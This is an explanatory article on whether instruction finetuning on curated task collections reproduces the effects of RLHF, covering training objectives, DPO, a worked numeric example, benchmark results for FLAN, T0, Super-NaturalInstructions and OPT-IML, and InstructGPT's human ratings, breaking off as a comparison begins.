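# Instruction finetuning on curated task collections, and whether it reproduces the effects of RLHF

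## How instruction finetuning and RLHF change a language model

Instruction finetuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of turning a language model that continues text into one that carries out requests. A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Instruction finetuning then trains the base model to imitate demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the answers it should give. RLHF trains the model on people's judgments of which answers are better. The standard recipe starts with instruction finetuning and then adds RLHF. OpenAI made this recipe prominent in 2022 with InstructGPT, a finetuned version of GPT-3.

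Adding human judgments to training takes a lot of work and computation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call RLHF "complex and often unstable". It involves training several models and repeatedly generating new answers from one of them during training. Developers could skip RLHF if imitating enough good examples gave the same result, which depends first on what each kind of training can teach.

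### Why a base model continues instead of answering

A base model gives high probability to whatever tends to come next in documents like the prompt. Questions on the web often come in lists, so a base model may well follow a question with more questions. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book gives the example of a model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) gave a 137-billion-parameter base model the sentence "The dog runs" and asked for it in French. The model continued the sentence in English with "The dog runs after the cat". Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old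 with text about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

A base model that fails to follow an instruction may still be able to do the task. Wei and colleagues found that the base model scored near zero on most generation tasks when given plain instructions, so for their baseline tests they used prompts that look like pretraining text, with the answer as the natural continuation. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes OpenAI's finetuning as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and reports that it took less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. If the model already has the abilities, a modest number of demonstrations might be enough to bring them out.

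The effect of instruction finetuning depends heavily on the kind of examples used. The cheapest source is a task collection, a set of existing language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions and answers. Wei and colleagues built one, FLAN, from 62 public datasets, with ten hand-written templates for each. In one item, the model is given the sentence "I packed up my belongings" and has to choose between two possible causes, hunting for a new apartment or moving out of the old one. The target answer is the second option, word for word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a different kind of request as typical of what OpenAI's customers typed: "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career." A program can mark the apartment question because it has one right answer, but the career request has many acceptable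 answers and even more poor ones, and they differ by degrees. A list might be thoughtful or generic, or it might give bad advice, such as telling an exhausted person to resign tomorrow.

### What supervised finetuning optimizes

Supervised finetuning (SFT) raises the probability of the answers in a set of demonstrations. Instruction finetuning is SFT on many tasks, each stated as an instruction. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss, which training makes as small as it can, is

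$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the answer's next token after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. A token at probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a token at 0.1 adds 2.3, so training works hardest on the tokens the model found unlikely. This is the pretraining loss on different data, with one change that the RLHF Book describes: developers mask the prompt. The sum runs over the answer's tokens only, and the model learns to produce answers without also learning to produce users' questions.

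The SFT loss includes only the demonstrated answer. Probabilities sum to one, so raising that answer's probability lowers the probability of others, but no term in the loss determines which ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that maximum likelihood does not distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking a different synonym. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) rewrites the SFT update as a reinforcement-learning update and shows that the implied reward is zero for every answer except the demonstrated one, so a close paraphrase gets the same reward as an insult. This is one of several formal equivalences between imitation and reward-based training, and their assumptions matter a good deal.

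In a real network, undesirable answers may not even become less likely, because the same parameters produce both good and bad answers. *ORPO* (2024) reports a pilot experiment on a small model, OPT-350M, with a dataset that pairs preferred chatbot answers with rejected ones. Training used only the preferred answers, with no penalty on the rejected ones, and the probability of the rejected answers also rose, sometimes above that of the preferred answers. Some of that rise is probably harmless, since both kinds of answer are chat replies on the same subject and a base model initially gives any such reply a low probability.

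### RLHF step by step

RLHF usually begins with SFT on demonstrations, so that the model's answers are good enough to be worth comparing, and people then compare them. The method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which asked people to choose between pairs of one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots. About an hour of such choices was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. The paper used choices because people can often recognize good behavior that they could not demonstrate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) makes a similar argument for text, that comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Comparisons also seem to work better than numerical scores, because *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler,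 Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores.

Next comes the reward model, a network that gives any answer to any prompt a single score. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

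$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Chess players will know the idea from Elo ratings, a comparison that Christiano and colleagues draw themselves. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 2 means 88%, a gap of 4 means 98%. The reward model's parameters $\phi$ then minimize, over all recorded comparisons between a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$,

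$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Labelers can produce such pairs quickly. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields between six and 36 pairs per prompt. But the pairs are noisy. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons between summaries. A comparison also doesn't show whether both answers are bad. As Liu and colleagues stress, adding 10 to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the loss, because it contains only differences between rewards.

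The last step trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of the answers the model itself produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model that training started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's answers, and the weight $\beta$ sets its price. In practice an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the parameters by small amounts so that high-scoring answers become likelier.

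The penalty has two jobs, according to Stiennon and colleagues: it keeps the answers varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores mean something. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show why variety needs protecting. Without a penalty the best strategy is to give the single highest-scoring answer every time, and this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best achievable model has an exact form:

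$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Each output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

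### A worked example

Suppose that for some prompt a model gives one of only three answers: a good one with probability 0.2, a mediocre one with probability 0.5 and a harmful one with probability 0.3. Let their rewards be 2, 0 and −2, and let $\beta$ be 1. The exponentials of the rewards are about 7.39, 1 and 0.135. Multiplying each by the answer's original probability gives about 1.48, 0.50 and 0.04, which add up to 2.02. Dividing by that total gives the optimal probabilities, about 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02.

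| | Good | Mediocre | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Starting model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Optimum of the KL-penalized objective | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| SFT on the good answer, run to the end | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SFT on the good answer, stopped at 0.73, the rest shrinking in proportion | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The penalty keeps the optimum from favoring the good answer even more. A model that always gave the good answer would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, for a net of 0.39. The optimum gets a reward of 1.42 and a penalty of 0.72, for a net of 0.70. Halving $\beta$ raises the probability of the good answer to about 0.96.

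On this one prompt, SFT does better than RLHF if training runs to the end, because it removes the harmful answer completely, while RLHF leaves it at 2%. SFT is therefore the better choice when a good demonstration exists and the prompt is expected to recur. But most prompts that real models receive have no demonstration, and the training only partly carries over to them, so the result is closer to the table's last row. Consider two models that both give the good answer with probability 0.73. The first gives the mediocre answer with probability 0.25 and the harmful one with probability 0.02, and the second has these two probabilities swapped. Both have an SFT loss of 0.31, but their average rewards are 1.42 and 0.96. Since the SFT loss doesn't distinguish between them, any preference for the safer model has to come from the base model's existing tendencies, demonstrations on other prompts,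 or chance.

### DPO, or preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. If the best model is the reference model reweighted by rewards, then the rewards are recoverable from the two models' probabilities, up to a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. In the example, $\log(0.73/0.20)$ is about 1.3 and $\log(0.25/0.50)$ is about −0.7, and the gap of 2 is exactly the gap between the good and mediocre rewards. The Bradley–Terry model needs only gaps, so the constant drops out and the reward model with it, leaving a loss that trains the language model on preference pairs directly:

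$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

This is the reward model's loss again, with $s_\theta$ in place of the reward. An answer's score now measures how far training has raised its probability, for the given prompt, above the reference model's. Each update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down, and pushes harder when the model currently scores the pair in the wrong order. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that both probabilities can therefore fall together, with the lost probability going to answers outside the pair. Take the good and harmful answers from the example as a pair. If the good one falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while the harmful one falls from 0.3 to 0.001, the loss drops from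 0.69 to below 0.01, and the mediocre answer's probability rises to 0.9.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model about ten times as large. RLHF beat imitation in that project, but there are at least three possible explanations. The SFT model had imitated summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts, which the labelers rated below the RLHF models' output. The RLHF model had also received comparisons and trained on its own answers. Summary length explained about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters.

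A finetuned model may respond poorly because its demonstrations were careless, or because they were good examples of something nobody asks for. For example, a model trained on multiple-choice questions about apartments may write a dull list of career ideas, but this is weak evidence about the limits of imitation. The remedy would be better demonstrations, without any preference data. An experiment can test this by keeping the SFT loss and changing only the examples.

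A preference pair records that one answer is worse than another, which the preferred answer alone does not. To test whether this extra information helps, an experimenter would keep the prompts and candidate answers the same, then train one model on only the preferred answers and another on the pairs. But SFT data can also reflect judgments about which answers are better. In rejection-sampling finetuning, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes it, an SFT model produces several answers to each question and is then trained, with the ordinary SFT loss, on the correct ones. Those judgments determine which answers are kept, but the training data do not include the rejected answers. Demonstrations copied from a model trained with RLHF similarly reflect other people's preferences. A successful SFT model may therefore owe much to preference data that others collected.

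Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just produced, which exposes it to the answers it actually gives. During SFT, by contrast, the model predicts each token after a flawless beginning that a person wrote. In use it continues from its own text, including any mistakes, and one odd token can lead to a stretch of text unlike anything in the demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues trace the idea of such compounding errors to older research on imitation learning in robotics and control.

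The common methods combine these ingredients differently:

| Method | Answers the model trains on | What the training signal conveys |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Written in advance | Copy this |
| Rejection-sampling finetuning | Sampled from the SFT model | Copy this if it passed |
| DPO | Pairs, usually collected in advance | This one is better than that one |
| RLHF | Sampled from the current model throughout | A score for each answer |

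DPO is therefore a useful control. If it matches RLHF, the comparisons explain RLHF's effects, and if it falls short, on-policy training may explain the gap. Early evidence on whether on-policy training matters is mixed. Ziegler and colleagues compared RLHF on a fixed set of judgments with a version in which people kept judging new answers as the model changed. Labelers preferred the version with fresh judgments 71% of the time for Reddit summaries, but there was no real difference for making text more cheerful or more descriptive. Both versions updated the model on its own samples, so the experiment tests only the effect of where the judgments come from, which is part of the question. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) found that reinforcement learning on comparisons became more efficient than SFT on demonstrations once the model had passed a certain quality. That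 fits the idea that most of the improvement comes from imitation and judgments refine the result, though this experiment also combined comparisons with on-policy training.

### What counts as reproducing the effects

The natural measure of usefulness is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. A fair test trains two copies of the same base model, one on demonstrations alone (SFT) and the other with the full RLHF process, and compares their answers to new requests of the kind people actually send. If judges prefer the SFT model's answers about half the time, SFT has reproduced the effect. High scores on a multiple-choice benchmark would not establish this. The win rate can also mislead, because judges may favor longer answers and, as Ouyang and colleagues concede, a hired labeler can misjudge what a prompt's author wanted.

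Harm needs to be measured separately, because rare bad answers barely affect a win rate. Suppose a judge compares the RLHF optimum from the worked example with the SFT model that stopped early, always picking the better answer and choosing at random when they tie. The RLHF model wins 51% of the time, which most experimenters would call a draw, yet the SFT model gives the harmful answer five times as often. Reproducing RLHF's effect on harm would mean matching its rate of toxic, false or dangerous answers, including on prompts unlike any in the demonstrations. It would also mean not refusing ordinary requests more often, since a model could avoid harmful answers by refusing everything, but it would then be useless.

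RLHF does not reduce harm by a fixed amount, because the reward model learns whatever the judges preferred. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first while they produced training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A comparison is fair only if the people writing demonstrations and the people judging answers get the same instructions. Matching an RLHF model can also be a modest achievement, since OpenAI described its own, at release, as "far from fully aligned or fully safe".

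## Benchmark tests of models trained on task collections

Most of the early evidence on instruction finetuning comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups turned existing datasets into task collections, finetuned models on them, and measured how well the models did on tasks left out of training. None of these groups trained on preference data, so their results show how well models can do on benchmarks when finetuned on demonstrations alone.

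### Turning datasets into instructions

Task collections are built mostly with templates, which turn labeled records into demonstrations. *Instructions and Alignment* (O'Connor, 2025), which reproduces a textbook draft by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin, gives an example from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The record contains a premise (no weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet), a hypothesis (weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq) and the label 2, a code for contradiction. The template is: "Suppose {premise} Can we infer that {hypothesis}? Yes, no, or maybe?" A program creates the demonstration by filling in the slots and translating the label into "no". The same template works for all the other records, so it can produce a hundred thousand demonstrations without anyone writing a new answer.

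Most collections use several templates per dataset so that the model doesn't tie a task to one wording. Up to three of FLAN's ten templates for each dataset reverse the task. For movie reviews labeled positive or negative, a reversed template has the model write a review. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) used templates that 36 people at 24 institutions contributed through an open call. One of their prompts for spotting paraphrases is written as if by an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether two questions are duplicates that can be merged.

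The datasets then have to be mixed in sensible proportions, because the largest may be a hundred times the size of the smallest. FLAN draws examples from dataset $i$, which has $n_i$ examples, with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\min(n_i, K)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, K)}$$

where the cap $K$ is 3,000. A dataset of 30,000 examples therefore appears no more often than one of 3,000, and ten times as often as one of 300. The same problem arises between whole collections. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, pooled eight of them at Meta, and without an adjustment 71% of the training examples would have come from a single one, Super-NaturalInstructions, and only 5% from FLAN. They also varied the cap on individual datasets. Every capped mixture beat the uncapped one on average, though the exact value mattered little once it was below about 4,000.

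The last step is to set aside tasks for testing. Withholding one dataset isn't enough, because collections often contain many versions of the same task. Super-NaturalInstructions alone includes 25 datasets that test some version of NLI, so the 25th is hardly a new task for a model trained on the other 24. Wei and colleagues therefore sorted FLAN's 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type. For each cluster they tested, they trained a separate model without any of that cluster's datasets. For the NLI test, they also left out paraphrase detection, which is similar. They acknowledge that these boundaries are partly a matter of judgment. Iyer and colleagues also checked for shared text by searching for 13-word overlaps between training and test tasks and examining about 14,000 suspicious pairs by hand.

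### FLAN and its ablations

FLAN, the 137-billion-parameter model that Wei and colleagues finetuned in 2021, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both were tested zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompt. FLAN even beat few-shot GPT-3, which was given solved examples, on 10 datasets. But GPT-3 is a different base model with different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finetuning. The 20-of-25 figure also uses the FLAN template that did best on development data for each dataset. That seems fair enough, since OpenAI had tuned GPT-3's prompts by hand too.

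A cleaner comparison is between FLAN and its own base model. Iyer and colleagues list scores for both on 15 of the datasets, where the average was 52.5% for the base model and 62.3% for FLAN. The gains varied widely. Accuracy rose from 41.8% to 77.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but fell from 81.0% to 80.2% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. *Introducing FLAN* (Bosma and Wei, 2021) reports improvements over zero-shot prompting on 21 of 25 tasks.

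Instruction finetuning helped least on tasks that resembled pretraining. On seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks that ask for the end of an unfinished sentence, FLAN beat its base model on only three. Wei and colleagues attribute this to instructions being redundant when the task is to continue the text. Sanh and colleagues found some direct support for this with their model T0. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, T0's median accuracy was 33.7% with instructions in the prompt and 57.9% without.

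Wei and colleagues also ran three ablations, experiments that remove or vary one ingredient at a time. In the first, they held out three clusters and trained on one to seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with nearly every addition (sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing) and had not leveled off at seven. Because they always added the clusters in the same order, the results don't show which ones helped most.

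The second ablation tested whether the instructions matter, since training on many tasks might help even without them. One version of the training data gave only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. Another put the dataset's name before each input. Models trained on either version did substantially worse than FLAN on unseen tasks. FLAN therefore seems to learn something about how instructions relate to answers, beyond general practice at language tasks.

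In the third ablation, Wei and colleagues finetuned models of five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. The two largest, at 68 and 137 billion, improved substantially on unseen tasks, but the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity, leaving none for learning to follow instructions in general.

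### T0 and the puzzle of the small models

Results from T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, soon cast doubt on that explanation. Sanh and colleagues trained it on a mixture much like FLAN's, holding out four types of task at once: NLI, pronoun resolution, sentence completion and choosing between the senses of a word. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets despite being about 16 times smaller. A 3-billion-parameter version also improved over its base model on held-out tasks, at a size where FLAN's training method had reduced performance.

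Sanh and colleagues point to two differences. Their base model was a version of T5 that Google had pretrained first to fill in missing stretches of text and then to continue text. Their prompts were also more varied, which seems to have helped. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 datasets, and adding reversed tasks raised it on 9 of 11. Wei and colleagues had seen almost no benefit from extra templates, perhaps because their templates were more alike.

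Later work with T5 makes model size an even less likely explanation for FLAN's failures below 8 billion parameters. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) trained T5-large, which has under a billion parameters, on 757 tasks. It scored 48.0 on unseen tasks, while an 11-billion-parameter T5 with no instruction finetuning scored 30.2. A small model can therefore learn to follow instructions for new tasks, and FLAN's failures probably had more to do with its base models or its templates.

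### Super-NaturalInstructions and a comparison with InstructGPT

Super-NaturalInstructions is a collection of 1,616 tasks of 76 types, in 55 languages, contributed by 88 people. Its instructions are much longer than FLAN's. Each has a definition averaging 57 words, usually with a few examples of correct and incorrect answers. Wang and colleagues held out 12 of the task types and trained a T5 model, Tk-Instruct, on the rest. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Every model in the comparison received the task's definition and two solved examples.

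| Model or method | Parameters | ROUGE-L on 119 unseen English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer of a solved example | none | 28.5 |
| T5, no instruction finetuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained directly on the test tasks | 11 billion | 74.3 |

InstructGPT is an RLHF model, so this is a rare benchmark comparison between a task-collection model and an RLHF model. Tk-Instruct, the task-collection model, scored nearly 10 points higher with a sixteenth of the parameters. However, it had an advantage because it had trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly this format, with a definition and two examples. Familiarity with the style of instruction can matter a lot, and T0's ability to handle new tasks apparently depended on it. T0 had beaten GPT-3 on most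 of its own test, but here it did barely better than copying an example's answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were too different in style from the prompts T0 was trained on.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised scores on unseen tasks by a roughly constant amount, but 64 examples of each task worked about as well as thousands. This early plateau fits better with the idea that the model learns what sort of answer an instruction calls for than with the idea that it mainly learns the tasks themselves, since more examples would be expected to help with the tasks. The gains from adding tasks fit the idea that it needs many different instructions to learn this.

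### Pooling the collections

In late 2022, Iyer and colleagues combined existing task collections into a pool of 1,991 tasks. They used about 1,500 of these to finetune OPT, Meta's openly released counterpart to GPT-3, at 30 and 175 billion parameters. Finetuning took about 2 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the number processed in OPT's pretraining. They tested the models on new types of task, new tasks of a type seen in training, and new examples of tasks seen in training. Adding training tasks improved results on the first two and made no difference to the third.

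Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) compared the collections themselves in *The Flan Collection*. They trained a copy of the same base model, a 3-billion-parameter T5, on each collection and gave all the copies the same tests. One test was MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects, so guessing scores 25%. The last column of the table gives the results without solved examples in the prompt.

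| Collection | Tasks | Training examples | What it added | MMLU, same 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (2021) | 62 | 4.4 million | Ten templates per dataset, whole task types held out | 41.4% |
| P3, the source of T0's data (2021) | 62 | 12 million | Varied prompts from volunteers | 46.1% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions (2022) | 1,616 | 5 million | Long definitions, many more task types and languages | 35.6% |
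| OPT-IML (2022) | 1,991 | 18 million | Eight collections in one, three degrees of novelty | not tested |
| Flan Collection (2023) | 1,836 | 15 million | Mixed prompt formats, more reversed tasks, tuned proportions | 50.3% |

Task counts are rough, because each group defines a task differently, and they are a poor guide to benchmark results. Super-NaturalInstructions has 26 times as many tasks as the original FLAN but did worse. The comparison left out OPT-IML because Meta had not released its processed data. But about 94% of OPT-IML's tasks also appear in the Flan Collection, and its 175-billion-parameter model scored 49.1% on MMLU, slightly below the 3-billion-parameter T5. Longpre and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their templates and prompt formats, but say that differences in pretraining and architecture may also have contributed.

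Longpre and colleagues ran ablations to find which of the additions mattered. Removing reversed tasks lowered the model's MMLU score from 50.3% to 41.7% but did not change its accuracy on familiar tasks. Training on a mix of prompts with and without solved examples improved results on both kinds of prompt, and including examples in as few as 5% of training prompts was enough to improve results on prompts without them. Performance on familiar tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks, while MMLU scores kept rising up to the full set of about 1,800 for every model except the smallest. Longpre and colleagues warn against assuming that still more tasks would help without attention to their variety and quality.

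### New abilities or easier prompting

These scores could rise because finetuning teaches a model to do more, or because it makes existing abilities easier to reach with an ordinary prompt. OPT-IML offers the best evidence for separating the two, because Iyer and colleagues tested the same models with several sets of prompts. One test was StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story. With the carefully tuned prompts that OPT's developers used, which go back to GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter base model scored 82.9% and the finetuned model 83.3%. When scores were averaged over a varied set of volunteers' prompts, the base model dropped to 57.0% and the finetuned model rose to 95.0%. The base model could evidently do most of the task already, but only with a well-chosen prompt.

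Including solved examples in the prompt can provide some of the same improvement as instruction finetuning. On 14 standard tasks with tuned prompts, finetuning raised the 175-billion-parameter model's zero-shot average from 61.4% to 68.2%. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the difference was negligible, with the base model at 69.9% and the finetuned one at 70.3%. On FLAN's test sets, where the prompts were less careful, five examples raised the base model only from 40.6% to 45.8%, and the finetuned model stayed about 20 points ahead. Instruction finetuning on a task collection thus lets users get much of the benefit of expert prompting with ordinary wording, which is a large practical gain even if it adds few new abilities.

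Pretraining has always included some instruction training, although all of these comparisons assume that the base model has had none. Sanh and colleagues note that many websites consist of trivia questions followed by their answers, which is exactly the training data for a question-answering task. They suspect that such accidental demonstrations explain much of what base models can do zero-shot.

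Some developers also deliberately include task data in pretraining. Longpre and colleagues' timeline of collections lists two early cases, ExT5 in 2021, which used 107 tasks, and the bilingual Chinese–English model GLM-130B in 2022, which used 77. GLM-130B scored 44.8% on MMLU with examples in the prompt, slightly above the 43.2% scored by the 30-billion-parameter OPT-IML. Iyer and colleagues did the reverse, adding ordinary pretraining text to their finetuning data. They found that results on unseen tasks improved until this text made up about 10% of the training and then got worse, and they settled on 5%.

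Pretraining on task data makes the before-and-after comparison harder to interpret. If a base model has already been trained on thousands of instructions with their answers, finetuning may add little to its scores because the demonstrations had their effect during pretraining. The supply of such data has grown greatly since these experiments. O'Connor's 2025 slides describe open instruction datasets with tens to hundreds of millions of pairs, many of them built from the same sources, including Aya, which has 503 million instructions in 114 languages. To measure the effect of instruction finetuning on a recent base model, researchers would first need to know how much of this data was used in its pretraining.

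### What the scores leave out

Holding out whole task types is a demanding test of transfer, and the models passed it often enough to show that demonstrations of some tasks improve performance on others. The test works because the held-out tasks have answers that a program can check. Often the model doesn't have to write an answer. For multiple-choice tasks, Sanh and colleagues and Iyer and colleagues used rank classification, which computes the probability the model gives to each option and counts the most probable as its choice. A base model that would respond to the question with three more questions can still get full marks this way, so the method doesn't detect the fault that a user would notice first.

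Wang and colleagues scored written answers, which they consider more realistic. But their measure, ROUGE-L, is based on shared wording and has its own biases. If the reference answer is "No", a model that writes "No" gets a perfect score of 1. A model that writes "No, the passage implies the opposite" gets about 0.29 in the usual form of ROUGE-L, which combines precision (here 1/6, because one of the six words matches) with recall (here 1). Many people would prefer the second answer. InstructGPT could have lost some points this way if it tended to explain its answers, although the two solved examples in each prompt showed what form the answer should take.

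Bias in ROUGE-L probably does not explain the whole gap between InstructGPT and Tk-Instruct. Wang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare models' answers with the reference answers, and the workers' ratings correlated almost perfectly with ROUGE-L across models. The workers rated Tk-Instruct's answers at least as good as the reference 77% of the time. But they judged answers to benchmark questions, most of which call for a word or a short phrase, and Wang and colleagues list the skew toward short responses among the collection's limitations.

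Developers also use benchmark scores to decide what goes into a collection. Iyer and colleagues tried adding some ordinary conversations to OPT-IML's training data, hoping to make the model better at responding to people. The conversations made up just 0.5% of the data, but they lowered the average zero-shot score from 46.0 to 44.8, mostly because the model became worse at giving answers in the exact format required. Its score on word analogies fell from 17.2 to 10.4. They left the conversations out of the final model. Longpre and colleagues likewise rank dialogue among the least useful data for MMLU. A developer who selects data by benchmark score can therefore end up removing the examples closest to conversation. The OPT-IML result is only weak evidence about well-written demonstrations of an assistant at work, because the conversations were casual chat and the model trained on both sides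 of them.

RLHF can lower benchmark scores. Longpre and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback had done well on open-ended tasks but got worse at many traditional ones. A task-collection model could therefore score higher on benchmarks while people preferred how the RLHF model answered their own requests. Ouyang and colleagues tested this possibility by training GPT-3 on FLAN and T0 and asking labelers to judge the results.

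## Human ratings of GPT-3 trained on tasks, demonstrations and preferences

Ouyang and colleagues finetuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in three ways, using task collections, answers written by hired labelers, and RLHF. Labelers then compared how the models answered prompts from OpenAI's customers. The results, from early 2022, roughly show how much a developer gains from better demonstrations and how much from adding preference data, although differences between the training sets make the comparison less precise.

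### Three kinds of training data

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI, after testing how well they recognized and handled sensitive content. They wrote the demonstrations, ranked answers to train the reward model, and judged the finished models.

| Training stage | Prompts | Written by labelers | Typed by customers | What labelers added |
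|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labelers wrote most of the prompts used for demonstrations. Customers seldom typed instructions into the original GPT-3, so OpenAI needed labelers to write some to train its first instruction-following model. Labelers often wrote one instruction with several solved examples, and OpenAI made several training prompts from it, each with a different set of the examples. The 12,725 demonstration prompts therefore cover a smaller number of tasks. The demonstrated answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for labelers' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts.

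The researchers trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations for 16 passes through the data and called the result the SFT model. Its loss on held-out demonstrations showed overfitting after one pass, but further passes still improved both its reward-model scores and its human ratings.

The researchers finetuned one GPT-3 model on FLAN and another on the data behind T0. FLAN had 1.2 million examples. T0's data had 96 million, so they sampled 1 million to keep the amounts comparable. They saved copies of each model during training and kept the one whose answers the reward model scored highest, which in both cases had trained on 896,000 examples. The FLAN model's score leveled off after about 400,000, so more training on the same data probably wouldn't have helped. They also chose the final SFT model by reward score, so preference data helped select all three models, although they trained only on demonstrations.

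InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from a second SFT model, which had trained on the same demonstrations for only two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Comparing InstructGPT with the first SFT model therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Extra passes had improved the first model's ratings, so InstructGPT probably had a weaker starting point, and reinforcement learning may have added more than the comparison shows.

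### Win rates

The test prompts came from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. Labelers compared each model's answers with those of a baseline, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, chosen because its performance was near the middle of the models tested. They preferred InstructGPT's answer 73.4% of the time, the FLAN version's 29.8% and the T0 version's 26.8%. Labelers therefore preferred the SFT model's answers more than twice as often as those of either the FLAN or T0 version, though the paper calls these two versions "slightly worse" than the SFT model.

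Labelers also compared InstructGPT with other models directly:
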